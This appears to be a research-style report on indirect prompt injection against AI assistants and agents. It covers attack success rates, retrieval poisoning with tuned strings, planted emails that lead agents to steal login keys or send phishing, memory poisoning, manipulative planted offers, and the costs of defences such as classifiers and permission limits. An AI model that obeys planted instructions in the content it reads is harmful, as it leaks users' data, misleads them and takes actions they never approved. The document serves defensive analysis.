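Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether planted instructions found on real sites worked. They chose 100 different instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages that contained them. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 runs. The instructions were fixed, and each combination was tried only once.

The models followed the injected instructions in 81 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was 3.9% when they received only a page's plain text and 1.1% when they received its HTML markup. Small models followed the instructions most often, in 8% of runs with plain text. Markup can reveal that a passage is hidden, a clue that is lost in plain text. The extractors in office tools also usually produce plain text.

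The lower rate with markup is partly misleading. Pages with all their markup were sometimes too long for a model to process, and about a fifth of those runs ended in an error. The failed runs produced no summary, so the model had no chance to follow the planted instruction. In six runs across the whole test, a model warned about the instruction and then followed it.

Developers' own tests use more dangerous attacks and newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, found that Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections from OpenAI's automated attacker, up from 96.23%. The share of attacks that succeeded therefore fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. OpenAI had also used an automated attacker to train Astra, so the model may do less well against unfamiliar attacks. These rates are averages for single queries and don't show how often a persistent attacker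 would eventually succeed.

OpenAI worked with Gray Swan, a company that sells security tests for AI, on an outside test using 1,810 attacks selected from collections made earlier in 2026. The attacks tried to make agents that write code, use other software or operate a computer take harmful actions, such as stealing data or making payments. When the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% against Astra with its safeguards on. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 27.0%.

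In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reported lower attack success rates for Claude Opus 5. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces the results from a Gray Swan benchmark. Attackers succeeded in 0.2% of single attempts against Opus 5 and at least once within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases. The rates for its predecessor, Opus 4.8, were 0.5% and 5.5%. Meta's Muse Spark, the best-performing model from another developer, had a rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts.

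Attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 8.5% against Astra, but this fourfold gap is not a reliable measure of their relative resistance. The two tests probably differed in their attacks or settings, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 20.0% in the results for Opus 5 and 27.0% in OpenAI's report. Attacks succeeded against Opus 5 a tenth as often as against Sol in the same test, and against Astra about a third as often. That still favours Opus 5, but one shared reference point is a weak basis for a precise ranking.

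An adaptive attacker, who revises the planted text after each failure, is a harder test than a fixed collection of attacks. VentureBeat reports that an adaptive tool from Gray Swan succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 in a coding environment, and that Anthropic's safeguards reduced this to 2.09%. The attack success rate against the same model was 0.5% on Gray Swan's general benchmark, but the tasks also differed, so adaptation may not explain the whole gap.

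Anthropic also gave an adaptive attacker up to 100 attempts in each of its browser test environments. With improved safeguards, 1.4% of all attacks against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded. The share of environments in which at least one attack succeeded could be much higher if the successes were spread across many environments.

Opus 5 did better still in the browser, where The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 test scenarios. The result is strong, but the test is small. An agent that failed in 1% of such scenarios would still have about a 27% chance of passing all 129. The scenarios also involved Anthropic's own software, and another company might use the same model without the same safeguards.

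The table sets out these tests. "Collected" means that the testers used a stock of existing attacks.

| System | Test published by | Type of attack | Attempts counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 models, plain text | Khodayari and colleagues | Collected from websites | One | 3.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | From an automated attacker | Average per query | 0.21% |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | OpenAI, with Gray Swan | Collected | Success within 15 | 8.5% |
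| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, with Gray Swan | Collected | One | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic, with Gray Swan | Collected | Success within 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding, with safeguards | Anthropic, with Gray Swan's tool | Adaptive | One | 2.09% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, browser, with safeguards | Anthropic | Adaptive | Average over up to 100 | 1.4% |

Models tend to resist direct injections better than indirect ones. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports low failure rates for attacks typed into the chat and higher rates for those arriving through tools and outside content. A vendor's failure rate for direct attacks is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a stranger's email.

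Even the best results come from models in test environments, not from office products, which also have their own extractors, retrieval systems and permissions. The tests also mostly count harmful actions, but a model that refuses to send out a file might still accept a supplier's false account of its prices. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), Google's account of defending its own office programs, describes indirect injection as a problem that a company can't solve once and then stop working on.

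### How repeated attempts add up

A low success rate can still give a persistent attacker a good chance. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 - p. If n attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one has no bearing on the others, they all fail with probability (1 - p)^n. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore:

1 - (1 - p)^n

In Gray Swan's benchmark, a single attempt against Opus 4.8 had a 0.5% chance of success. Suppose each email an attacker sends has the same chance of misleading an assistant. If the attacker sends 200 emails, the probability that they all fail is 0.995^200, or about 36.7%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63.3%.

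Published results show that real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates after 1, 10 and 100 strong attacks. VentureBeat gives them for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer without safeguards. The next table compares the reported rates with those the formula predicts from a single attempt.

| Model | Single attempt | Number of attempts | Predicted | Reported |
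|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99.2% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

Every reported rate is lower than predicted, and the gap is largest after many attempts. One likely reason is that some situations are much easier to attack than others. If one company in 200 has an assistant that always obeys a certain email and the other 199 have assistants that never do, the average success rate is 0.5%, but sending the email 200 times to one of the 199 achieves nothing. When the chance of success differs between targets, repeated attempts on the same target are less likely to succeed at least once, on average across targets, than a formula based on the average rate predicts.

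An attacker who can see a support bot's replies may improve with each attempt, whereas the sender of an email attack like EchoLeak may learn nothing until it works. The defender can react too, for example by blocking the sender after the first suspicious message.

Attempts against different companies can also succeed or fail together. If an attacker sends the same text to 200 companies that use the same assistant, it may fail at nearly all of them or succeed at many. An average of one success per 200 attempts could come from a long run of failures followed by one wording that works at many companies until the vendor blocks it.

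Safeguards and the type of task can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported that safeguards lowered the success rate of prompt injections against Opus 4.6 after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against the same model succeeded, even without safeguards.

### Why so few victims are known

In May 2026, Darktrace's *Comment les attaques par injection de prompt transmises par email peuvent cibler* reported only a handful of confirmed victims of prompt injection. Darktrace sells email security and has a commercial reason to stress the danger, which makes this low count more credible. There may be few known victims because successful attacks are rare, or because they leave few traces.

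Several findings suggest that prompt injection attacks are rare. The malicious text on the web is mostly crude, and the best models now resist most known attacks. Google says that criminals consider whether an attack is worthwhile, and that prompt injection used to be difficult and unreliable. Ordinary phishing already works, so a criminal has little reason to spend weeks on an attack that depends on which assistant the victim uses and what the victim asks it.

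We can infer more from the lack of reports for some types of harm than for others. People who lose an account or money usually notice and complain. The Instagram thefts became public, and a supplier whose payment goes to a criminal will eventually ask for the money. If prompt injection often caused such losses, we would expect to know of more than a handful, although investigators might record some as ordinary fraud without checking the assistant.

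Data theft is easier to miss, because the evidence may exist only in the logs of the company that runs the assistant. Microsoft could check for victims of EchoLeak, but a smaller supplier may not keep such logs or check them.

A slanted answer, as in the examples of the supplier's quotation and the builder's invoices, may leave no sign that anyone would recognise. The lack of known victims is therefore fairly good evidence against frequent theft of money and accounts, weaker evidence against frequent theft of data, and almost no evidence against frequent slanted answers.

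The number of reported attempts can depend heavily on whether anyone looks for them. Within months of the Parauapebas ruling in May 2026, other Brazilian courts reported hidden commands, some of which their own software had detected. Publicity may also have given lawyers the idea, so these cases don't prove that the practice was already common.

The companies that run AI assistants could provide better evidence by searching a sample of the emails and files their tools have processed, counting those with planted instructions and checking what the assistant did next. Microsoft did the first part for one type of attack when it counted links in real email that try to alter an assistant's memory. Counting how often assistants followed the planted instructions would help to distinguish rare attacks from unnoticed ones.

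## Which deployment patterns carry the most exposure?

The most exposed AI tools read text from strangers, search private records, and can send data out or act without approval. Inbox-wide assistants, sales agents connected to public forms, and groups of agents that pass work to one another often do all three. A single attack on an essay grader or contract reviewer usually does less damage, but these tools read text from people who gain directly from a wrong answer.

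A company can compare its tools by working out what has to happen before planted text does harm in each one, and how likely each step is. There are too few confirmed victims to rank the tools by past losses.

### The risk as a chain

An attack works only if someone plants text in material the tool can reach, the tool retrieves it, the model follows it, and the result is a harmful answer or action. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) also divides attacks into stages, but it counts everything up to the text's arrival in the context as one stage. Separating entry from retrieval is useful because an email can sit in a mailbox for months without the assistant retrieving it.

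The average harm to expect from one type of attack is then:

Expected harm = P(enters) × P(retrieved | enters) × P(followed | retrieved) × P(harm | followed) × size of the harm

P(followed | retrieved) is the probability that the model follows the text once the tool has retrieved it. Most published attack success rates estimate only this probability. For example, Khodayari and colleagues found that models followed 1.6% of instructions from real websites, but they gave the models the pages directly instead of having a tool retrieve them.

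Multiplying a retrieval rate by a success rate makes sense only if both describe the same attack. *AgentCanary* (2026), a set of security tests for agents, found that blending an instruction into ordinary task material made it less conspicuous but often weaker. Combining the best retrieval rate from one experiment with the best success rate from another could therefore describe an attack that nobody can carry out.

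### Two deployments with invented numbers

Suppose a company that makes packing machines has two AI tools. Its buyer uses a summariser that reads one supplier's file at a time. Its sales staff use an agent that reads enquiries from a public web form and can search the customer database. The figures below are invented and cover one year.

| | File summariser | Sales agent |
|---|---|---|
| Someone plants text where the tool can reach it | 10% | 60% |
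| The tool retrieves the text | 100% | 90% |
| The model follows it | 5% | 5% |
| Harm results | 60% | 50% |
| Chance of harm in the year | 0.3% | 1.35% |
| Size of the harm | £20,000 | £400,000 |
| Expected harm | £60 | £5,400 |

The summariser's chance of causing harm is 0.10 × 1.00 × 0.05 × 0.60 = 0.003, and the sales agent's is 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.0135. The sales agent is 4.5 times as likely to cause harm, and the harm is 20 times as large, so its expected harm is 90 times that of the summariser. Most of the difference comes from what the agent can reach rather than how often strangers attack it.

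The absolute figures are very uncertain. If each of the four probabilities could be off by a factor of two, the result could be off by a factor of 16 in either direction. The comparison between the two tools is more reliable because some errors affect both. If the model actually follows planted text 0.5% of the time, both totals fall to a tenth, and the sales agent's total is still 90 times the other tool's.

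The figure of £5,400 a year can also mislead because it is an average, and the company actually faces a small chance of losing £400,000. The company would also need a separate calculation for each kind of harm, since injected text that easily slants a summary might rarely succeed in extracting data.

### Who can supply the text

A public form or email address lets anyone supply text. Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body for large AI developers, notes that agents dealing with public channels are more exposed to untrusted input. A contract-review tool may read text from only one outside party, but that party has a strong motive to influence the tool. The other party can also be identified and sued, unlike an anonymous stranger.

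Exposure also depends on how many people's tools retrieve the planted text. An email reaches one employee's assistant, but *The Promptware Kill Chain* points out that a single poisoned resource can affect every user whose tool retrieves it. A planted page in a support bot's shared knowledge base could mislead thousands of customers with no further work by the attacker.

### How one item gets selected among thousands

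A tool is certain to read a file that its user selects, but the user decides whose file that is. If the tool searches a whole mailbox instead, it can read a stranger's email that nobody selected, provided that email outranks the genuine ones in the search.

Many experiments put the planted text directly into the context, so it doesn't have to compete with other documents to be retrieved. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues, January 2026) tested this competition on 11 public document collections, the largest of which held 8.8 million documents. It used 100 questions for each collection, planted one item per question, and checked whether the system ranked that item among its top five results.

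A planted instruction by itself never reached the top five search results. Adding a string of five to ten tokens tuned to the expected question put it there almost every time in seven of the collections. In harder collections, about 15 tokens typically raised the rate above 80%. Producing the string cost as little as $0.21 per question with a commercial embedding model, which converts text into numbers so that a search can compare meanings.

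The size of the collection made no visible difference, so a company can't assume that a large archive will protect it from a malicious email. Having several genuine documents that closely matched the question did help. Planted text is therefore most likely to work when an employee asks about something the company's own files hardly cover.

The attacker still has to guess what the employee will ask and which embedding model the tool uses. A string tuned on a small model from the Qwen family worked only 10% of the time on OpenAI's model, although strings tuned on OpenAI's model worked 74% of the time on average across the models tested. Chang and colleagues tested only searches based on meaning, whereas many products also match keywords (hybrid retrieval) or use a second model to re-sort the results.

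In *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026), an attacker who knew two randomly chosen words from each question exposed a hybrid retrieval system to planted text in 39.5% of 162 long questions. Hybrid retrieval therefore doesn't always exclude such text. The figure doesn't show how much safer it is than a search based on meaning alone, because the experiment used a different attack.

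Some attackers have little trouble getting their documents retrieved. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) tested attacks that altered documents and then ran the complete search again. Only about a fifth of the attacks failed because the system no longer retrieved the altered document. Supplier C, in the earlier quotations example, has this advantage because its file is a quotation, so a search for quotations should find it. There is no similar reason to expect a stranger's email in the results.

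An agent that searches several times during one task has several chances to retrieve planted text. *SoK* (2026), a survey of such agents, calls this a compounded risk because each search can bring in material that the previous one missed.

### From a retrieved email to a harmful action

Chang and colleagues also tested what happened after retrieval. They took the emails of one employee at Enron, a collapsed energy company whose emails are public, and had a model write ten questions that this employee might ask. They planted one email for each question and repeated the tests five times. One aim was to make an agent run a program that stole the user's login keys.

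The system retrieved the planted email for every question in this test. GPT-4o working as a single agent ran the program in only 2 to 4% of trials. A group of cooperating agents built on GPT-4o ran it in 72 to 80%, depending on how the researchers had prepared the email. The researchers suggest that the agent that ran programs saw only a request from a trusted teammate, without the suspicious email or the user's original question.

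That explanation fits the ServiceNow case, in which an agent that read tickets passed a stranger's request to agents with more access. But the researchers also adapted the planted instructions for the group, so the group's structure may not explain the whole increase. With the smaller GPT-4o mini, the rate rose much less, from 22–26% for a single agent to 36–42% for the group. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may resist planted instructions better.

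GPT-4o's behavior as a single agent also depended on the task. It rarely ran the program, but it sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in 92 to 98% of trials. Sending email was part of its normal work, while an unexpected program looked dangerous. A company that tests its assistant only with obviously hostile commands could therefore overestimate how safe it is.

### Whose permissions the tool uses

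According to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026), tool access and delegated authority are "often stronger predictors of risk than model size". This makes sense for leaks and unwanted actions, because a model can only send files it has access to. These factors are a poor guide to the risk for AI graders, whose vulnerability differed widely in the Wharton study although none had any special access.

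An assistant that uses the employee's own permissions can still reach far more than the employee normally looks at. People Matters explains that old sharing settings, public links and overly broad groups can open confidential files to people who were never meant to see them. Michael Bargury of Zenity argues that companies' permission systems relied on people giving up when a search became tedious, and that agents don't get tired. An attacker can therefore use a planted email to steal files from a forgotten folder that no employee would have found.

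The danger is greater when a tool has its own account with wide access. In *Confused Deputies in Slack*, Beede describes a month-long authorised attack on two AI agents that a company was using in Slack. The agents acted through service accounts with more permissions than the person making the request. In conversations with several participants, one agent leaked other employees' Gmail and Zoom data. Beede also tricked an agent into posting a phishing message to a channel for all staff. Disconnecting the agent from GitHub, a site for storing program code, did not end its access.

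Permissions determine what an attacker can collect, but the attacker also needs a way to receive it, such as an outside link, an image address or a support ticket that an outsider can read.

### Tools that act without being asked

Planted text can take effect at once in a tool that acts on every incoming message, like the copy of McKinsey's customer-service agent. Such a tool also handles more messages, and *AgentCanary* warns that even at moderate success rates, successful attacks add up as agents act on their own more often.

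Proactive assistants also suggest things the user hasn't requested. Wang and colleagues used such assistants in their October 2026 experiment, in which a provider planted text in its own offer. Each test covered 144 combinations of task, user profile and quality of offer. The planted text had the largest effect in the environment where simulated users had seldom accepted the offer without it, raising acceptance from 9.5% to 86.9%.

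The provider had no information about the users, but the planted text asked the assistant to connect the offer to whatever information it had about them. This connection had the largest effect. In the same environment, with GPT-5 playing the users, they accepted the offer 43.8% of the time when the text only promoted it and 79.9% of the time when the text also asked the assistant to use personal details.

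The researchers then showed users different versions of 43 of these recommendations. A generic pitch of about 970 words persuaded 60.5% of them, while a version of about 338 words that correctly matched the offer to the user persuaded 90.7%. Every version that described the wrong configuration for the user failed. The assistant's access to private information made the pitch persuasive, even though none of that information reached the provider.

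A smaller test allowed up to five exchanges between the user and the assistant about requests such as taking on unpaid work or attending an event. With planted text, the assistant supported the provider's goal at some point in 23 of 25 conversations, compared with 8 without it. Users fully agreed in 6 conversations with planted text and 2 without it. The assistant often persisted after an objection, but most users still refused. The sample of 25 conversations is too small for a precise estimate.

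The study tested only proactive assistants, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from making unrequested suggestions. A buyer who asks for a recommendation might be just as easy to steer, but that buyer has at least decided to buy something and may have other quotations to compare.

### Tools that remember

Once planted text is in an assistant's memory, it doesn't have to be delivered again or retrieved by a search each time, so one successful injection can create many chances of harm. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia says the risk is greatest when an assistant "remembers things and is allowed to do things". He adds that attackers do not yet use memory poisoning widely, although Microsoft has found businesses trying to use it for advertising.

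A model can recognise a planted memory without removing it. In a test in *Bad Memory* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 noticed a planted rule promoting a brand and refused to follow it, but left the user to decide whether to delete it. The rule therefore stayed in memory, and the model would have to resist it again in later sessions.

### Whether a person checks the source

A person who compares the answer with the original document can catch a false figure or a missing charge, even if the planted text that caused it is hidden.

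People often check less than the design assumes. In a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 42.1% of software practitioners said they sometimes reduced or skipped their review of an agent's reasoning because of time pressure, fatigue or too much information. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people who read a detailed list of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. The inflated refund in the task-tampering benchmark would be that kind of error.

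The order of checking matters too. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites research showing that people agree with an AI system's decision more often if they see it before forming their own. A teacher who sees a false mark of 9 before reading an essay may therefore be a weaker safeguard than one who marks the essay first. The research did not test teachers reviewing manipulated grades, so the size of the effect there is unknown.

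### Nine deployments compared

The table applies these features to nine common designs. It describes typical versions, and a particular product may have more or less access.

| Deployment | Who can plant text | How the tool comes to read it | Most serious likely harm | Does it meet the lethal trifecta? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-file summariser | The file's author | The user chooses the file | A false or incomplete summary | Usually not |
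| Inbox-wide assistant | Anyone who can send an email | It searches for an answer to a question | Theft of emails and files | Yes, if it can send data out |
| Public-form CRM agent | Anyone on the web | Staff ask about new enquiries | Theft of customer records | Yes, if it can send data out |
| Support bot with account powers | Anyone who contacts support | It reads every message | Loss of a customer's account | Sometimes, but the harm doesn't require it |
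| Contract reviewer | The other party | A lawyer uploads the contract | The client accepts a bad term | Usually not |
| Essay grader | Each student | It reads every essay | A false mark | No |
| Court filing assistant | Each party to the case | Staff open the filing | A slanted summary influences a decision | Usually not |
| Proactive purchasing assistant | Anyone who lists an offer | It looks for offers by itself | The user buys a worse product | Not necessarily |
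| Cooperating agents | Anyone who can reach one of them | One agent passes on a request | Anything the agents can do together | Often, when counted as a group |

The public-form agent is more exposed than the inbox-wide assistant in one respect, because sales staff want to look at every new enquiry. An attack on the inbox-wide assistant may leak more confidential material, since that tool can search many kinds of it. Which tool carries the greater risk depends on the company's data and how each tool can send it out.

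The risks are almost the opposite for an essay grader. Every essay comes from someone with an interest in the mark, and the tool has to read all of it, so an injected instruction can easily reach the model. One false mark does much less harm than the theft of a customer database, but false marks can recur with every class and may decide whether a student passes.

A new feature can also move a product to a different row. A single-file summariser that gains mailbox search becomes an inbox-wide assistant, and a contract-review tool that starts displaying images from outside addresses may be able to leak a client's notes. A company that assessed a tool before buying it would have to assess it again after such an update.

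### Where the lethal trifecta works, and where it misses

Willison's lethal trifecta is a good test of a tool's exposure to data theft. When he introduced it in June 2025, he listed 17 products, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat, in which researchers had reported leaks of this kind since April 2023. ForcedLeak, SalesBleed and ReLeak have since fitted the same pattern. The test is also quick, because a company only needs to know what the tool can read and where it can send data.

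In *New prompt injection papers* (2025), Willison acknowledged that the trifecta covers only data theft. He welcomed Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a broader test that replaces "can send data out" with "can change state or communicate externally". Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a customer's account. Under this rule, an unsupervised agent should not combine either ability with both untrusted input and access to private data or sensitive systems in one session.

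The broader test covers the support bot, which reads messages from strangers and can view and change accounts. It may not cover a grader that reads untrusted essays and records marks but has no other access, because that grader arguably has only two of the three properties. A school could bring the grader under the test by counting the mark book as a sensitive system, but not if the grader only suggests marks to the teacher. Meta excludes misinformation in an agent's response from the rule as a "lower consequence" outcome. That is reasonable for a bad restaurant recommendation, but not for misinformation that causes someone to fail a course or lose a lawsuit.

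*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) goes further, claiming that any prompt injection that causes real harm must either send private data to an unauthorised destination or trigger a capability the agent was not supposed to have. An injection that makes an AI grader report a false mark does neither, because the school authorised the grader to report marks. The claim is more convincing for the programming agents the paper studies, which do damage mainly through the files they read and the commands they run.

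Restricting the form of a model's answer doesn't solve the problem either. *L3M* (2026) describes a setup in which an isolated model reads an untrusted bug report and can answer only "yes", "no" or "unclear". Planted instructions can't reach the main agent, but the paper concedes that "a wrong no is still wrong". An AI grader's answer is almost as restricted, and the mark is what a dishonest student wants to change. Companies that use AI to write compliance documents face a similar risk. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tests planted text that makes a model omit or falsify information in those documents.

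*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) calls the missing requirement "judgment integrity", meaning that a decision should depend only on the parts of the untrusted text that are relevant to the task. A tool grading an essay should therefore consider the student's argument and ignore a request for full marks. Relevant text is harder to separate out in a contract, where a flattering description of a liability limit is part of what the lawyer has asked the tool to assess.

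A company can allow for this by also asking whether the person who wrote the text benefits if the tool reaches a particular conclusion about it, a question the trifecta omits. For essay graders, court filing assistants and contract reviewers, the answer is nearly always yes, even if the tool has no access to private records or the internet.

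## Which defences reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

No single defence stops every planted instruction, so a well-protected tool both makes the model less likely to follow one and limits the harm if it does. Chu argues that a check on one layer of an agent can't detect an attack confined to another, which is a further reason to combine defences. Most defences make the tool complete fewer tasks, take longer or need more human attention.

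Several of the measurements come from AgentDojo, a test suite of 97 everyday tasks in banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. Researchers run an agent on these tasks with and without planted instructions to measure how often attacks succeed and what share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes.

### Cleaning files before the model reads them

A tool can look for hidden text while it still has the original file. One method is to turn each page into an image, read the words from the image and compare them with the words extracted from the file. Words that appear only in the extracted text are suspect, however the author hid them. *PhantomLint* (2025) argues for detectors that don't depend on one hiding method, because text can be hidden in so many ways.

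A detector can also check a file's structure for clues, such as text placed outside the page. *CrackedPDFs* tested a detector that combines these clues with the wording. It correctly classified 95.9% of 1,946 PDFs, half of which contained a hidden prompt. PromptGuard, an existing injection classifier, missed many of the prompts when it received only the extracted text, which lacked the colours and positions that showed a person couldn't see them.

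The researchers generated these one-page PDFs themselves and don't claim the detector would do as well on real files. Another detector in the same study got perfect scores, but further checks suggested it had learned quirks of the test files. A seller's accuracy figure can be misleading for the same reason.

The main drawback of removing hidden text is lost content, since speaker notes, comments and image descriptions are often legitimate. A tool can instead show the user each hidden passage and ask whether to include it, which keeps the content but gives the user another decision to make. Galileu, the Brazilian labour court's tool, alerts its user when it finds hidden text. None of these measures affects instructions in visible text.

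### Marking third-party content and training the model

Two defences take little programming. When the tool builds the context, it can put markers around third-party content and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. It can also repeat the user's request after each document, so that the genuine request comes last.

In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) tested markers and repetition of the user's request on three open models, using three kinds of planted instruction. Against the most effective kind, markers lowered the attack success rate from 26% to 23% on one model and from 22% to 13% on another. Repeating the request worked better, but 12 to 17% of attacks still succeeded. These measures barely reduced usefulness, and two of the models completed more ordinary tasks with them than without.

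Developers can also train a model on examples in which a document contains a command and the correct response ignores it. They have to repeat this expensive training for each new model, but customers benefit without doing anything. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra against an automated attacker, and falling attack success rates in developers' reports suggest that such training helps. But it mainly teaches a model to distrust commands. Zhang and colleagues point out that the model may still accept a false statement as evidence if the statement is relevant to the task.

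### Injection classifiers

An injection classifier can reject a suspicious document or remove only the suspicious passage. Yu and colleagues tested a classifier that rejects any text above a risk threshold. It cut the success rate of the strongest attack to between 4 and 6%. But even when nobody was attacking, one model completed only 37% of ordinary tasks with the classifier, compared with 84% without it. Removing only the suspicious passage can disrupt ordinary tasks much less, as it did in the task-tampering experiments, though the classifier used there missed many false statements.

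With a classifier in place, an attacker has to get past two models instead of one. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) write in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that this makes attacks harder but can't guarantee that none will succeed. An attacker with access to a similar classifier can keep revising the text until it passes, so a company that relies on a classifier has to keep updating it.

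### Extracting only the needed fields

Tools often fetch more data than they need. An agent that wants a supplier's email address may retrieve the whole contact record, including a comments field that could contain planted instructions. Yu and colleagues reduce this risk by having the model specify, before it sees the data, which items it expects, in what format and within what limits. A model then extracts only the items that meet this specification and discards the rest, so an instruction can't pass as a date or an order number.

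This doesn't work when the user wants a whole email summarised, so the researchers added another check. It gives the text to a model and detects whether the model tries to use a tool. If the model does, the check removes the passage responsible.

Together, the two steps reduced the success rate of the strongest attack to about 0.5% or less on all three models. They also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agents completed, by between a fifth and more than half, depending on the model and the order of the steps. This was partly because models with stronger reasoning more often mistook ordinary text for a trigger and deleted something the task needed.

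The method also misses a false value in the right format. In the researchers' example, a user asks an agent to pay a doctor, and planted text gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address is in a valid format, so the agent pays the attacker. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) contributes 78 test tasks for this kind of substitution, because earlier benchmarks had neglected it. The tool-use check would also miss planted text that only slants a summary, since that requires no tool.

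### Blocking images, links and other exits

If planted text gets past these measures, the tool can still stop data from leaving. It can strip images and links from its answers, or allow only those that point to approved sites. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a more selective rule. It treats a link to any unapproved site as a public channel, so the tool could include one in an answer based on public pages but not in one based on private files.

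A filter that allows images and links only from approved domains doesn't have to judge whether a text is hostile. It fails when the approved list includes an address attackers can use, as happened with Salesforce's expired domain and the Microsoft services that forwarded requests to other servers. It also doesn't stop data from leaving through a calendar entry or a reply to a support ticket. Users lose some pictures and clickable links, and an administrator has to maintain the list.

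Email is harder to restrict because people want an assistant that can write to outsiders. A second model can check each draft for private information and send unsafe drafts back for rewriting. According to *Cost-Efficient Privacy Enforcement for Email-Generating LLM Agents under Strategic Information Requests* (2026), this can become expensive because one unsafe draft may need several rounds, and an attacker can provoke more. In a test on 149 tasks, using a small local model to rewrite each draft before the check reduced both the leaks and the extra cost.

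### Narrow permissions

Restricting which files a tool can open limits what it can leak. David C recommends that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, an assistant that reads a stranger's email could not search the company's files until it had finished with the email and cleared it from the context. A support bot can follow the same rule by accessing only the logged-in customer's records.

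Software can also narrow permissions for each task. Before the agent reads any documents, a model chooses the functions that the user's request requires, and the software disables the rest. In tests by Yu and colleagues, this "tool filter" cut the success rate of the strongest attack to 6–8% and reduced the agent's usefulness much less than the classifier did. An attack can still succeed if it needs only the functions left enabled for the task.

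The table gives their results on gpt-oss-120b, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, in that order. "Tasks completed" refers to runs without an attack.

| Defence | Tasks completed | Success rate of the strongest attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62%, 49%, 84% | 26%, 22%, 30% |
| Markers around third-party content | 70%, 51%, 80% | 23%, 13%, 25% |
| Repeating the user's request | 69%, 55%, 77% | 15%, 12%, 17% |
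| Injection classifier | 39%, 34%, 37% | 4%, 5%, 6% |
| Tool filter | 65%, 44%, 72% | 6%, 6%, 8% |
| Field extraction, then the tool-use check | 48%, 29%, 45% | 0.5%, 0%, 0.1% |

The researchers used fixed attacks and did not revise them to defeat each defence, so a determined attacker might do better.

Restricting an agent's permissions can't protect the contents of an action it is allowed to take. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) gives the example of an invoice for $500 with a planted instruction to report the total as $50. The user wants a summary and the agent writes one, so a check on which functions it used would find nothing wrong.

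### Human approval

Many tools ask the user to approve an email, a payment or a change to a record. Approval works best when the user knows what the action should look like. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider it a light burden for someone reviewing an email on a desktop computer, but a heavier one for someone using a voice assistant. They also reject an exception for messages to colleagues because, although these keep data inside the company, an attacker could use one to ask a colleague to ignore a security alert. Even a careful user may miss data hidden in an ordinary-looking draft.

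Frequent approval requests make people less careful. Suppose an employee approves 60 actions a day and one in 5,000 is malicious. The employee will meet a malicious one about every 83 working days, after approving thousands of harmless ones and getting used to approving without reading. Microsoft concedes that routine approval "scales poorly" and "erodes vigilance".

A company can ask employees for approval less often and give them more information each time. Microsoft proposes interrupting the user only when an action breaks a rule, such as by sending information to someone who did not already have access to it. The request can then name the new recipient and show which outside document influenced the action. The remaining requests should deserve more attention, although Microsoft's post reports no test of how well people judge them.

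### Designs that keep reading and acting apart

A tool can also limit the harm when planted text fools the model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set out the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What planted text can still do |
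|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results | Nothing through the results, though the tool can't handle requests its designers did not foresee |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any documents | Change the contents of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Falsify the answer about its own document |
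| Dual LLM | One model plans and never reads third-party content, while another reads it but has no tools | Alter what the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Alter the values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The tool drops the user's message once it has turned the message into, say, a database query | Influence the query, but not the wording of the reply |

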